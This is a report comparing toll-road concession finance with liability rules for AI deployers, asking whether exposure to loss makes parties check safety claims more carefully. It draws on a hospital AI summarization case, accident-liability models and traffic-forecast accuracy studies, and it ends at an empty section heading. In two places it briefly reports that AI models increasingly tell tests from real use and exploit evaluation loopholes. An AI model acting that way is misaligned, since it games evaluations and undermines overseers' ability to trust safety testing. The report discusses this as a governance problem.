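# Does Making Deployers Pay for AI Harm Improve Scrutiny of Safety Claims? Evidence from Infrastructure Concessions

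## Concessions, AI deployment and the question of who checks

An infrastructure concession is a contract under which a private company builds or runs public infrastructure for a fixed period and earns its income from users, the government or both. Governments have signed such contracts for decades, partly in the hope that investors with their own money in a project would test its forecasts more carefully than officials do. Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence rest on a similar hope that businesses will examine AI developers' safety claims before relying on them if they have to pay for the harm caused by the systems they deploy. This report compares the two because concessions have a long record of results, while AI liability has a very short one.

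Pieces Technologies sells hospitals an AI product that summarises patients' conditions and treatment for medical staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, where a hallucination is an incorrect or misleading output. Those claims led four major Texas hospitals to give the product patient data, according to the law firm WilmerHale in *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). The attorney general's office alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived the hospitals, as Fierce Healthcare reported in *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The company settled but disputed the official account of the settlement, as Legal Newsline reported in *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement*. The state pursued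 the seller over its advertising and treated the hospitals as the misled party.

Suppose instead that the hospital had to compensate any patient injured by a wrong summary. Would it check the advertised rate more carefully before signing? Checking it directly would take a lot of work. If the rate means errors per summary, clinicians would have to read about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors before the hospital could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000. (At exactly that rate, the chance of seeing no error in *n* summaries is roughly e^(−n/100,000), which drops to 5 per cent at *n* = 300,000.) The company had announced more than 5.4 million summaries, so there were enough for such a test, though they were spread over several health systems. With less work, the hospital could ask how the company arrived at the number, run a trial on a few hundred old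 records, have a doctor read every summary, or offer a lower price. It could also do none of these and hope that an insurer or a promise from the seller would cover any compensation.

### How a toll-road concession works

*Toll-Road PPPs* (Bull, Mauchan and Wilson, 2022), a World Bank guide to public-private partnerships, describes a toll concession as a contract in which a private partner pays some or all of the construction cost, runs the road for the contract period and recovers its money only through tolls. The government gets a road without paying for it up front and hands over demand risk, the risk that fewer people use and pay for the road than forecast. In return, it gives up most of the gain if traffic beats the forecast. The government still bears some risk, because the public will need the road even if the private partner goes bankrupt.

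The private partner is usually a project company that its owners set up for this one contract. The owners who promote the project are its sponsors. *Key players and roles*, part of a toolkit from PPIAF, a World Bank trust fund that advises governments on private infrastructure, lists builders, road operators and engineering consultants among the typical sponsors. Sponsors put in share capital, or equity, and lenders supply the rest, which the World Bank's *PPP Reference Guide* puts at 70 to 95 per cent of the total in many such projects. Lenders can normally collect only from the project company's revenue and have no claim on the sponsors' other assets.

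When tolls fall short, a road's sponsors lose money before its lenders do. In a hypothetical example, a road is forecast to collect $50 million a year in tolls, costs $10 million a year to run and owes its lenders $30 million a year, which leaves $10 million for the sponsors. If tolls are 10 per cent below forecast, the sponsors' share halves. At 20 per cent below, the sponsors get nothing, but the lenders are still paid in full. At 30 per cent below, the company has only $25 million to meet the $30 million payment, so the lenders lose money too. Tolls 20 per cent above forecast would double the sponsors' income but bring the lenders nothing extra. A lender therefore has little to gain from an optimistic forecast and a great deal to lose if tolls fall far enough below it.

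The builder usually works for a fixed lump sum and owes set damages for delay. These terms pass construction risk to the builder, meaning the risk that building costs more or takes longer than agreed. Lenders typically refuse the risk that nobody finishes the road and rely on the sponsors to absorb it, as PPIAF notes elsewhere. But builder and sponsor are often the same firm, and a construction company that owns part of the road can lose its equity and still make a net profit because of the building contract. Bull and colleagues warn that in a variant with little or no private investment, contractors can leave once they have been paid for what may have been a very lucrative construction job.

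That leaves the forecaster, a traffic consultant who estimates how many drivers will use the road and what they will pay. Everyone else's calculations depend on this estimate, but the consultant normally earns a fee and has no money invested in the road. The consultant risks only its reputation and, if investors sue over a bad forecast, damages.

Investors bear traffic risk under some contracts but not others. Under an availability payment, the government pays a fixed sum as long as the road is open and in good condition, which removes the lenders' exposure to traffic risk (PPIAF, 2022). The World Bank expects weaker analysis from private parties who do not bear that risk. This variation between contracts makes it possible to compare investors who stood to lose from a bad forecast with investors who did not.

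### The AI supply chain

An AI system also involves several parties. A developer builds a model or system and makes claims about its safety. A deployer, such as a hospital or a bank, uses it in its own work. Another firm in between may adapt a general-purpose model to medicine or lending, acting as the developer towards its customers while relying on someone else's safety claim. The system can also harm third parties, such as a patient whose summary leaves out an allergy or an applicant whom the bank's system wrongly turns down.

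The developer can lose sales and reputation, and can also lose money, depending on the contract and the law. The deployer has paid for the system and reorganized part of its work around it. A liability rule would also make the deployer bear the injured person's losses. The third party can lose their health or livelihood, and has rarely seen the safety report or had any say in the purchase.

A safety claim is the developer's statement about how a system behaves or what limits its risks, and the evidence for it. Deployers have plenty of documentation to read. Twelve companies published or updated documents in 2025 on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the second International AI Safety Report. They also found that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models now more often distinguish a test from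 real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. So a developer can believe its own safety claim and be wrong. Traffic forecasters are in much the same position. Bull and colleagues attribute bad forecasts to error, uncertainty about the future and bias, and only part of the bias is deliberate.

### The argument that capital at risk brings rigour

Much of the debate over private finance took place in Britain, where from 1992 the Private Finance Initiative (PFI) had companies finance and build schools, hospitals and other facilities in return for annual public payments. The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee, in *Private Finance Projects and off-balance sheet debt* (2010), reported the supporters' view that "private capital at risk has brought much-needed rigour and efficiency" to public building. They reasoned that a contractor who had borrowed heavily to build would plan with care,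 because the public authority paid nothing until the building was complete. The banks added due diligence, the checks an investor, lender or buyer makes on a claim before committing money, because a failed project might not repay them.

The World Bank extends the argument from building costs to the choice of project. Investors' returns depend on accurate forecasts, so a tender can filter out bad projects, which may attract no bids if private firms must carry the revenue and cost risks. But investors charge for taking these risks, which makes private finance more expensive than public finance, as the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending auditor, points out in *Lessons learned* (2025).

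The Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, told the Public Accounts Committee for its report *Government's use of private finance for infrastructure* (2025) that private firms have an incentive to manage risk and do more checking at the start of a project. But it attributed the extra checking to skill, saying that private firms tend to have access to more experienced people. A liability rule puts a deployer's money at stake but doesn't give it the ability to judge a forecast. A hospital facing a large potential bill, for example, would still need someone who could find the flaws in a safety evaluation.

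Opponents deny that risk is really transferred. The trade union Unison told the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee that the transfer was "often illusory", because the public sector had too often rescued failed contracts. David Metter of the PPP Forum, an industry body, replied that by the time a government steps in, the shareholders and lenders have already lost their money, and probably the contractors and insurers too. Both can be true of the same project, since a rescue may follow heavy private losses.

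Sometimes, though, the risk stays with the public sector. Transport for London guaranteed 95 per cent of the debt of Metronet, a consortium upgrading the London Underground. Steve Allen of Transport for London told the committee that the guarantee "did blunt some of the incentives" expected from private finance, including the banks' rigour in policing the contracts. The committee called the case exceptional, and such guarantees were not standard. The case still helps the supporters' theory more than it hurts it, because it illustrates how removing lenders' exposure also removes some of the checking.

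A newer objection is that governments may check less once a contract has transferred the risk to someone else. Bruce Dalgleish, a partner at the firm P2G, told the Public Accounts Committee that governments sometimes mistake risk transfer for risk management and take false assurance from it. When the contractor Carillion went into liquidation, the government had to complete two hospital projects. If officials do check less, extra private checking may partly replace public checking instead of adding to it.

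Neither camp had much data. The Lords complained in 2010 that the shortage of hard evidence encouraged unsupported claims, and in 2021 the government's own infrastructure authority could not complete an evaluation of PFI's benefits because its data did not support meaningful conclusions. British testimony is also more informative about construction than about forecasts of use, since the public sector usually kept demand risk in these projects.

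### What would count as scrutiny

Scrutiny here means checking that can change a decision. An outsider can look for it in the effort a party puts into checking, the accuracy of its resulting beliefs, and the decisions or prices that change as a result.

Effort is the easiest to observe. Before committing to a road, sponsors may pay for traffic counts and surveys of drivers' journeys, model the surrounding network and rerun the model under different assumptions, as PPIAF describes. A hospital's equivalent would be a trial on its own records. But people can spend a lot on checking and still believe what suits them. The harder test is accuracy, meaning whether estimates such as a lender's traffic forecast or a hospital's estimate of the error rate come closer to what then happens.

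Decisions include refusing to finance a project, charging a higher interest rate, demanding more equity, or requiring a doctor to approve each summary. Scrutiny had a visible result in India, where the World Bank reports that several toll-road projects attracted no bidders, in some cases because the demand forecasts were too high and in others because bidders thought the official cost estimates too low. A higher price on its own is weaker evidence of scrutiny. Bull and colleagues observe that after a run of failures many financiers will support only projects that protect them from the risk of low traffic, and that those already too exposed to that risk either charge heavily for taking on more or decline to lend. A bank that turns down every toll road is not examining individual projects. Convincing evidence would be that lenders whose estimates had improved were offering different terms to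 sound and unsound projects.

Whether risk changed how carefully parties checked is a separate question from whether the loss stayed where the contract put it. A bank may study a road for months because it fears for its loan, and then receive a bailout, meaning public money or a public takeover of debt that spares private parties a loss the contract assigned to them. Sponsors may win a contract on a forecast they hardly examined and lose everything they put in. The two questions are connected because, before signing, a lender decides how hard to check based on who it thinks will pay for a loss. The World Bank warns that investors who believe a government cannot let their project fail may force a renegotiation, a change to the contract's terms after signature that the original contract did not provide for. A history of rescues could therefore weaken checking even on roads that never need one.

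### Matching a forecast to a safety claim

The two arrangements line up fairly well, with the lender in the place of the deployer.

| | Toll-road concession | AI deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that others rely on | Traffic forecast | Safety claim |
| Who produces it | Traffic consultant | Developer |
| Who can check before committing | Lenders and sponsors | Deployer |
| What the checker can lose | Loans and equity | Compensation owed for harm |
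| Who else may bear the loss | Taxpayers and road users | Injured third parties |

The main difference, shown in the last row, is who bears the loss first. When traffic falls short, the loss is financial, and the first to bear it are parties who signed agreements. The sponsors' dividends shrink that same year and payments to the lenders suffer after that, without anyone having to sue. The lenders' capital is at risk from the day they lend. Taxpayers, who signed nothing, may pay in the end, but their government negotiated the contract on their behalf. When a hospital's system leaves out an allergy, the first to suffer is a patient who had no part in the agreement between developer and hospital. The hospital bears a loss only if the patient learns of the error, can trace the injury to it and has a legal claim that succeeds.

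## What economic models predict

In the standard economic model of accidents, a party must pay for any harm it causes and can spend money on care to make harm less likely. In the version in Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2008), the party spends x on care, and an accident causing harm h occurs with probability p(x), which falls as x rises. The party's expected cost is x + p(x)h, so it spends more on care as long as an extra dollar reduces expected harm by more than a dollar. Because the party pays for both its own precautions and the victim's loss, this level of care also minimizes the total cost to society.

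Checking a safety claim is an unusual form of care because it does not prevent harm by itself. If a hospital discovers that a system's advertised error rate is wrong, it avoids harm only if it then rejects the system or changes how its staff use it.

### A rule for when a check pays

Suppose a deployer will use a system unless a check turns up a problem. It puts the chance that the safety claim is false at q. A check costs c and has a chance d of revealing a false claim, and an undetected false claim leads to harm H. If the deployer pays for all of that harm, its expected cost is qH without the check and c + q(1 − d)H with it. The check therefore saves money on average when q × d × H is greater than c.

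Few deployers would expect to pay for everything. Let s be the share of the harm that the deployer expects to bear, and A its assets, which limit what it can lose. The deployer then pays for a check when

q × d × min(s × H, A) > c

where "min" means the smaller of the two amounts.

Suppose a safety claim has a 5 per cent chance of being false, and a false claim that goes undetected causes $100 million in harm. A check that costs $1 million would catch 60 per cent of false claims. For a deployer that bears all the harm and can afford to, the check is worth 0.05 × 0.6 × $100 million, or $3 million. If the deployer expects to bear only 30 per cent of the harm, the value falls to $0.9 million and it skips the check. A fully liable deployer with only $20 million in assets also skips it, because the check is worth only $0.6 million to it. Here, the check is worth its cost only to a deployer that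 stands to lose more than about $33 million.

Refusing a system also means giving up the profit from using it. If that profit is π, discovering a false claim saves the deployer min(s × H, A) but costs it π, and the condition becomes

q × d × (min(s × H, A) − π) > c

| Deployer's situation | Net saving from refusing a faulty system | Value of the $1 million check |
|---|---|---|
| Bears all the harm | $100 million | $3.0 million |
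| Expects to bear 30 per cent | $30 million | $0.9 million |
| Bears all the harm but has $20 million in assets | $20 million | $0.6 million |
| Bears all the harm, gives up $10 million in profit | $90 million | $2.7 million |
| Bears all the harm, gives up $70 million in profit | $30 million | $0.9 million |

A deployer that can fix the problem cheaply, for example by having a doctor read every summary, gives up much less than one that has to abandon the system. False alarms have the opposite effect, lowering the $2.7 million in the table to about $2.2 million if the check also wrongly fails 5 per cent of sound systems.

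Full liability can also lead a deployer to reject a system without checking it. In this example, using the system unchecked carries an expected loss of $5 million, so a deployer that expects only $2.5 million in profit will not take that risk. It will not pay for the check either, because at that profit the chance of using the system safely is worth only about $0.4 million. Liability would keep this deployer from causing harm, but nobody would learn whether the safety claim was true.

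The deployer has to estimate q, the chance that the claim is false, before it checks, and its estimate may be badly wrong. A deployer that puts q at 1 per cent values the check at $0.6 million, even if it is fully liable and has enough money to pay. More liability could still persuade it to check, but the penalty would have to be large enough to offset its underestimate of q.

### The share that comes back to the deployer

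Injurers sometimes escape liability because nobody can trace the harm to them, as Shavell notes with the example of pollution. He proposes raising damages to make up for the cases that escape. If victims succeed in three cases out of ten, courts would award the harm divided by 0.3, so that the injurer's expected payment equals the harm. Damages for a $100 million harm would then be about $333 million, which many deployers could not pay.

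Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan argue in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* that economists should distinguish between escaping a claim and being unable to pay it. The distinction matters for the checking rule. Suppose the developer has promised to cover 70 per cent of any harm. A deployer with $20 million still stands to lose all of it, because its remaining share is $30 million. If there is no such promise but victims have only a 30 per cent chance of winning, the same deployer expects to lose 30 per cent of $20 million, or $6 million, and the check is worth just $180,000 to it. When s is the chance of paying, it multiplies the smaller of H and A, so a low chance of liability further reduces an expected loss already limited by the deployer's assets.

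Insurance can preserve or remove the deployer's reason to check, depending on whether the insurer can tell who has checked. If it can, and it sets premiums equal to the expected loss, it would charge $5 million to a deployer that had not checked and $2 million to one that had, so a $1 million check would save $3 million in premiums. If the insurer cannot tell who has checked, everyone pays the same premium and a fully insured deployer gains nothing by checking. According to Shavell, buyers in that situation typically end up with only partial cover, which leaves them some reason to take care.

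### Deployers that cannot pay

A party is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one. Under strict liability, injurers pay for the harm they cause however careful they were. In Shavell's model of this rule, injurers with very few assets take no care, and above that level, care increases with assets.

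The limit on assets matters more when the size of the harm is uncertain. Suppose that a false claim has a 10% chance of causing $1 billion of harm and otherwise causes none. The average harm is still $100 million, which a deployer with $200 million could cover. But the deployer can't lose more than its $200 million, so its expected loss is only $20 million, and it has no more reason to check the claim than the deployer with $20 million. Liability therefore gives the weakest incentive to guard against rare and very large harms.

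Shavell also considered whether a party would take up a risky activity at all. An electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because it cannot lose more than it owns. An AI deployer could reason in the same way. If it had $20 million in assets and expected $25 million in profit that its owners could withdraw before any claim arrived, it would gain by using a system even if it knew the system was faulty, so it would have no financial reason to check.

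Under the negligence rule, the more common kind of liability, injurers pay only if they took less care than courts require. Shavell finds that this gives injurers with limited assets a stronger reason to be careful than strict liability does, because proper care removes their liability entirely. Suppose courts accept the $1 million check in the example as proper care. Leaving aside lost profit, checking then saves the deployer its whole expected payment, which is 5 per cent of its assets if the harm would bankrupt it. The check is worth its cost once assets exceed $20 million, compared with $33 million under strict liability.

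However, the chance that the check reveals anything, d, no longer enters this calculation. A weak check that satisfies a court is worth as much to the deployer as a thorough one. Shavell points out that the negligence rule works properly only if courts can determine the right level of care and observe what the injurer did. A court would therefore need some idea of what a good evaluation of an AI system looks like. Shavell's comparison of the two rules also depends on his assumption that care takes effort, not money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later analysis, finds that strict liability leads to more care than negligence when care costs money, as a check does.

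Governments can also require parties to hold minimum assets or buy insurance before they take up a risky activity. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem*, warns that such requirements may shut out some parties that should take part but have little money. Compulsory insurance tends to make parties more careful if insurers can observe how much care they take, and less careful otherwise.

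### Rescue and renegotiation

A party with ample assets may still ignore a possible loss if it expects someone else to cover it. The economist János Kornai called this a soft budget constraint. He was describing state-owned firms in socialist economies, which stayed open however much they lost and so hardly responded to prices, as Gérard Roland explains in Marginal Revolution's *Janos Kornai and the soft budget constraint* (2021). Maskin (1996) thought the more decentralised Western economies were far less prone to the problem, but not immune.

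Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, model why lenders keep paying for failing projects. In their model, lenders cannot tell good projects from bad ones at the start. For example, a bad project might cost $10 million to begin, need another $10 million to finish and then be worth $12 million. Nobody who knew the full cost would start it, but once the first $10 million has been spent, it makes sense to spend another $10 million for something worth $12 million. A promoter who foresees this has little reason to drop a bad project. Dewatripont and Maskin argue that spreading credit among many lenders lets them commit to refusing the second payment, which deters promoters from starting bad projects, but they add that decentralised lending puts too much weight on short-term returns.

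A half-built road is much like the unfinished project, and a government that needs the road is in the lender's position. For an AI deployer, the prospect of a rescue lowers s. In the example, a deployer with plenty of assets stops paying for the check once it thinks the chance of a full rescue is above two-thirds.

Insolvency and rescue probably affect different deployers. A small clinic may have too few assets to pay for the harm it causes, while a large hospital group could pay but may expect the state to keep it open. An insolvent clinic leaves its patients uncompensated, whereas taxpayers cover the losses of a rescued hospital group.

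In *Finance and Public-Private Partnerships*, Engel, Fischer and Galetovic (2014) similarly argue that if a concession's sponsor can use renegotiation to avoid the losses from a poor demand forecast, the contract no longer gives it a reason to forecast well. Firms that are good at lobbying then have a bidding advantage over firms with more technical expertise.

Some firms may bid low on purpose. Suppose a government awards a road contract to whichever bidder asks for the smallest subsidy, and a sound forecast of costs and tolls implies a subsidy of $50 million. A bidder that expects to gain $30 million in a later renegotiation can ask for $20 million and still break even, so it beats a careful bidder that asks for $50 million. The prospect of renegotiation reduces the value of a check, because the winner expects to bear a smaller share of any loss and to profit more from going ahead. An outsider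 may be unable to tell such a bid from an honest mistake, because auctions also tend to select the bidder who most overestimates the prize (the winner's curse).

Engel and colleagues also separate two risks that investors in a toll road bear. One is that the road may never repay its creditors, which they regard as a proper market test of the project. The other is that a good road may fail to repay its debt within a fixed contract term, for instance because the economy was weak in the early years. Investors have little influence over traffic in either case, but they can decline to finance a bad road. Similarly, an AI deployer usually cannot retrain the developer's model but can refuse to use it. Making the deployer pay for harm that no check could have predicted would raise its costs without giving it a reason to check more carefully.

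### Who invests in safety along the AI supply chain

So far each deployer has decided alone, but thousands of them may rely on the same safety claim. If 1,000 deployers each face harm of $1 million, the check is worth $30,000 to each of them and $30 million to the whole group, yet no single deployer would pay $1 million for it. The developer could do the safety work once for everyone at a much lower cost, and in principle its customers could reward it for doing so. Shavell notes that customers who fully understand a product's risks pay less for a risky one, which gives sellers the right incentives even without liability.

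*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines how well such rewards work when the customers are competing businesses. In the paper's model, one provider sells access to a language model to several firms, such as travel agencies that use it for customer-service chatbots. Only the firms face penalties or lose reputation when safety fails. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then bargains with the provider over its fee, decides how much safety training of its own to add, and chooses how much to produce. The provider's training benefits every firm, while the training a firm adds suits its own work better but doesn't help the others.

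More training reduces the cost of accidents, with diminishing returns. Each firm therefore has a target amount of training, where another unit would cost as much as it saves, and makes up the difference between the provider's work and that target. If the target is 100 units and the provider's work is worth 40, each firm adds 60. If the provider's work rises to 70, each firm adds only 30, and the final system is as safe as before.

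Competition pushes this target above the level that would maximise the industry's combined profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, although the industry as a whole gains nothing when those customers switch. With two firms whose products are close substitutes (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), each firm's profit is about 1.7 times as sensitive to its own accident costs as the industry's profit is. If doubling the training halves the accident costs, this extra sensitivity raises the target by about 29 per cent. Adding more rivals does not raise it further, because each new competitor reduces the other firms' profits and therefore their return on safety training. The target that maximises the industry's profit is a low standard for safety, because that profit leaves out any harm to customers that the firms do not pay for.

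The provider, by contrast, may invest too little, because it earns a return on safety only through its fees, and bargaining gives it only part of what its training saves the firms. Suppose that it captures half of the saving and has to quadruple its training to double the benefit to each firm. As long as the firms still add training of their own, it chooses a quarter of the level that would maximise industry profit. The firms would gain collectively by paying it to do more, but each bargains over its own fee after the provider has chosen how much to train. While the firms make up the shortfall themselves, underinvestment wastes money but does not reduce safety. The final system is less safe only where the provider, by training once for everyone, would have exceeded the firms' own targets.

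In an appendix, Tsoy makes the provider liable as well. If a regulator splits the existing liability between the provider and the firms, safety investment and profits do not change, because the provider recovers its share through higher fees. Additional liability encourages training by making accidents more expensive, but it also makes the business less profitable, which weakens the incentive to train. Safety investment rises overall if training can remove most of the added cost.

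This equivalence counts against the idea that it matters whether deployers or developers pay. But it assumes that every party can pay what it owes and that the firms know how safe the provider's AI model is when they negotiate their fees. It would not hold if a provider or deployer had too few assets to pay damages. Tsoy also limits the analysis to lower-impact errors, excluding catastrophic risks, where damages could easily exceed what any company owns.

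### How a weak safety rule can backfire

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) reaches a more worrying result. The simplest version of its model has one developer of a general-purpose system and one specialist that adapts the system for a particular use. A regulator announces a minimum safety level for either company or both. The companies then agree on how to share revenue, the developer decides how safe to make the system, and the specialist can make it safer. Safer products earn more, and each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds.

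In the model's numerical example, with revenue split evenly and no regulation, each company adds 0.25 to safety, for a total of 0.5. Suppose a regulator requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 0.49, slightly below the unregulated level, and requires nothing of the developer. The developer can then stop investing in safety, because the specialist must reach 0.49 on its own or leave the market. The developer's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, while the specialist's falls from 0.1875 to about 0.005, barely enough to keep it in business. Safety falls slightly, from 0.5 to 0.49. Any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect, and one just above 0.375 reduces safety by about a quarter.

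Strict requirements on both companies work far better in the model. A minimum of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist doubles the final safety level and raises each company's profit to 0.25. Both would have liked to agree on more effort, but neither could trust the other to deliver it without a legal requirement.

Tsoy finds no such backfiring and attributes the difference to the earlier model's simplified costs and less detailed treatment of competition and bargaining. The two models' equations differ in how firms choose their safety effort and when they divide revenue. In Laufer and colleagues' example, the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever it receives. Without regulation, a developer that cuts its own effort gets a less safe product and less revenue, so it has a reason to keep investing. The legal minimum removes that reason by forcing the specialist to make up any shortfall.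 Tsoy's firms make up the shortfall even without a legal minimum because they aim for a total level of safety, so a minimum has no effect unless it exceeds their target, in which case it increases safety. Tsoy's provider also negotiates its fees after training the model and earns less for a worse one, whereas Laufer and colleagues have the companies agree on the revenue split in advance.

The better model for a real hospital depends on what the hospital can add to the system it buys. A hospital that can have doctors review as many summaries as necessary resembles Tsoy's firms, while one that can only add a standard filter is closer to the specialist. A negligence standard for deployers would also work rather like a legal minimum, since deployers who met it would not be liable. If courts set the standard too low, developers might cut back as Laufer and colleagues describe.

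### What concession records can test

Neither supply-chain model contains a safety claim that could turn out to be false. The downstream companies know how safe the system is and decide only how much safety to add. The models therefore help predict who will pay for safety work, but not whether anyone will test a developer's claims. Concession records are more useful for testing the checking rule.

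If the share of the loss matters, investors who bear traffic risk should rely on more accurate forecasts than investors who receive availability payments. If the profit from going ahead matters, a builder that owns part of a road should check the traffic forecast less carefully than the road's lenders do, because it also profits from construction. Sponsors with little equity at stake should check less than sponsors with a lot. A study costs about as much for a small road as for a large one, so small projects should get less checking.

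Bidders who expect to be rescued should bid low and renegotiate later. Engel and colleagues list four signs that governments are using renegotiation to spend money early: low bids, payments for additional works, major renegotiations during construction, and bills left for later administrations. A sponsor that is paid more to build an extra interchange has not necessarily escaped the cost of a bad traffic forecast, so simply counting renegotiations would exaggerate how often losses return to the public.

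Even clear differences between contracts could have several explanations. Lenders may have skipped a check because they expected a rescue, because they had little at stake, or because they believed the forecast. Governments also choose which roads to offer under which contract. If they put traffic risk on investors mainly where demand is easy to predict, those investors' forecasts will be more accurate even if nobody checked them more carefully.

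Concessions also provide no estimate for AI of d, the chance that a check reveals a false claim. A lender can compare a traffic forecast with the records of similar roads. A hospital has fewer comparable cases, and checking is harder still if, as Bengio and colleagues reported, models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. In the example, if a check catches fewer than one in five false claims, even a fully liable deployer with unlimited assets would do better not to spend $1 million on the check.

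## Traffic forecasts compared with actual traffic

New toll roads have usually carried much less traffic than forecasters predicted. The main evidence is a four-year series of comparisons by the credit-rating agency Standard & Poor's, which ended with *Traffic Forecasting Risk Study Update 2005*. The first study covered 32 toll roads, bridges and tunnels around the world, and the last covered 104. Traffic in the first year of operation averaged 77 per cent of the forecast, according to a review by BITRE, an Australian government research bureau.

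A shortfall of that size can ruin a project. With traffic 23 per cent below forecast, the hypothetical road in the first section would leave its sponsors with nothing and fall $1.5 million a year short of what it owed its lenders.

The results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.26. According to Bull and colleagues, the worst facility carried 14 per cent of its forecast traffic and the best carried 51 per cent more than forecast. *Actual vs. Forecasted Toll Usage* (Prozzi, Flanagan and colleagues, 2008) reports that Robert Bain, who worked on all the studies, took the original forecasts from the documents used to raise the money. Investors could therefore read these forecasts before they committed themselves. In the first sample, 28 of the 32 forecasts were too high.

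The average ratio of actual to forecast traffic stayed between 0.77 and 0.80 through the fifth year, so the shortfall was not limited to the first year, when drivers might still be discovering a new road. Lemp and Kockelman (2009), in *Understanding and Accommodating Risk and Uncertainty in Toll Road Projects*, point out that only 25 projects had data for years one to five. Fitch, a rival rating agency, was more hopeful and found that many roads recovered from a bad start and later beat their forecasts. But a late recovery may not help a project that has to start repaying its construction debt soon after opening.

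NCHRP's *Traffic Forecasting Accuracy Assessment Research*, a review for a US highway research programme, reports that Standard & Poor's thought its sample probably made forecasts look too accurate, because it contained too many projects with good credit. A country's experience with tolls also seems to matter. In the 2003 study, the first-year ratio averaged 0.81 in countries that had charged tolls before and 0.58 in those that had not.

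Li and Hensher (2010) studied 14 Australian toll roads and could compare first-year traffic with the forecast on five of them, including two Sydney tunnels. Traffic on those five averaged 45 per cent below forecast. This shortfall was larger than in the rest of the world, but BITRE warns that five roads are too few to show that Australian forecasts were generally worse. The errors shrank by about 2.4 percentage points each year after opening. At that rate, a 45 per cent shortfall would take more than 18 years to close.

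### Toll roads and toll-free roads

Toll roads appear to have worse traffic forecasts than roads that governments build and let people use for free, the opposite of what one might expect if private money made forecasts more careful. Standard & Poor's *Traffic Forecasting Risk Study Update 2004* (2004) compared 87 toll roads with 183 roads studied by the Danish researcher Bent Flyvbjerg, more than 90 per cent of them toll-free. The ratio of actual to forecast traffic averaged 0.76 for the toll roads and 0.96 for the others. The individual results were about equally scattered in both groups, which suggests that toll-road forecasters were no less precise but tended to overestimate traffic.

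In *Traffic Risk in Toll Motorway Concessions in Spain*, Baeza and Vassallo attribute this gap to incentives. They argue that public bodies mostly forecast traffic on free roads, while concession bidders submit their own forecasts and gain from making them high. The comparison cannot establish that incentives caused the gap, though they may have, because Standard & Poor's and Flyvbjerg each assembled one of the samples and nobody matched the roads by country, date, length or type. Flyvbjerg's roads opened between 1969 and 1998. Toll-road traffic is also harder to forecast, because forecasters have to estimate how much drivers will pay to save time.

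Even the figure for toll-free roads is uncertain. Lemp and Kockelman give an average of 1.09 for what appear to be the same roads, which would mean that forecasters slightly underestimated traffic. The lower figure may leave out roads that carried more than twice their forecast traffic, which made up fewer than 7 per cent of the total.

More recent evidence suggests that tolls do not have to produce inflated forecasts. Odeck and Welde (2017) examined 68 Norwegian toll roads and found that the forecasts were only about 4 per cent too low on average. They credit a system in which one organisation oversees all the forecasting, uses standard software and has little or no reason to exaggerate. Forecasts for publicly funded roads can also be too high. In a 2013 report on EU regional funding, the European Court of Auditors examined 24 road projects in Germany, Greece, Poland and Spain and found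 that traffic was 15 per cent below forecast on average.

Whether drivers pay a toll is also a poor guide to who bears the traffic risk. Four of the first 32 projects in the Standard & Poor's series had "shadow tolls", under which drivers pay nothing and the government pays the company for each vehicle. Investors in such a road can still lose money on a bad forecast. The comparison with Flyvbjerg's roads did not sort projects by who bore that risk.

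### Forecasts that banks commissioned

Bain and Wilkins came closer in the 2002 study by separating forecasts commissioned by banks from those commissioned by other parties, and by sorting the projects by risk. Lemp and Kockelman report the averages.

| Project risk | First-year ratio, bank forecasts | First-year ratio, other forecasts | Later ratio, bank forecasts | Later ratio, other forecasts |
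|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.90 | 0.80 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| High | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The later ratios apply once traffic had settled, after about two years for low-risk projects, five for average ones and eight for high-risk ones.

Banks' forecasts were also too high, but by much less. The first-year gap grows from 10 percentage points on low-risk projects to 25 on high-risk ones. This fits the checking rule in the previous section, since a check is worth more when the claim is more likely to be false. But the gap could also grow because uncertain projects give everyone else more room to exaggerate. Much of the banks' advantage disappears after the early years, so they seem to have been especially good at anticipating a slow start. Lenders have a strong reason to care about this, because low early traffic may cause a project to miss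 its first debt payments.

This is the most direct evidence in these studies that a party's exposure to loss improves the forecast it relies on, but it is weak. Dividing 32 projects into six groups leaves about five in each, so one or two unusual roads could produce a gap of this size. Lemp and Kockelman give no margins of error. The agency kept the details of its risk index secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the projects in each class were alike. The comparison also appears to use different projects rather than two forecasts for the same road, and banks may have commissioned forecasts mainly for projects that were already well advanced and easier to predict.

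The "other" group includes public agencies, interest groups and bidders. Bidders also had money at stake, so the comparison does not separate people who could lose money from those who could not. It is more consistent with a difference between lenders and sponsors, since only sponsors gain when traffic exceeds the forecast. TransportXtra's *Should consultants get sued for errors in traffic forecasts?* quotes Denis Johnson, a former director at the engineering firm AECOM, making a similar point in an Australian consultation. He wrote that each party to a concession has its own appetite for risk and will want assumptions about the future to match.

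A lower forecast may therefore reflect caution more than better information. A bank that told its consultant to cut every estimate by a fifth would improve its average without learning anything about any particular road. But if the roads in each class were otherwise alike, the banks' forecasts were about 11 per cent lower than the others on low-risk projects and about 36 per cent lower on high-risk ones. This difference suggests some ability to tell risky roads from safe ones rather than a uniform cut, which is closer to this report's definition of scrutiny.

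### The winner's curse

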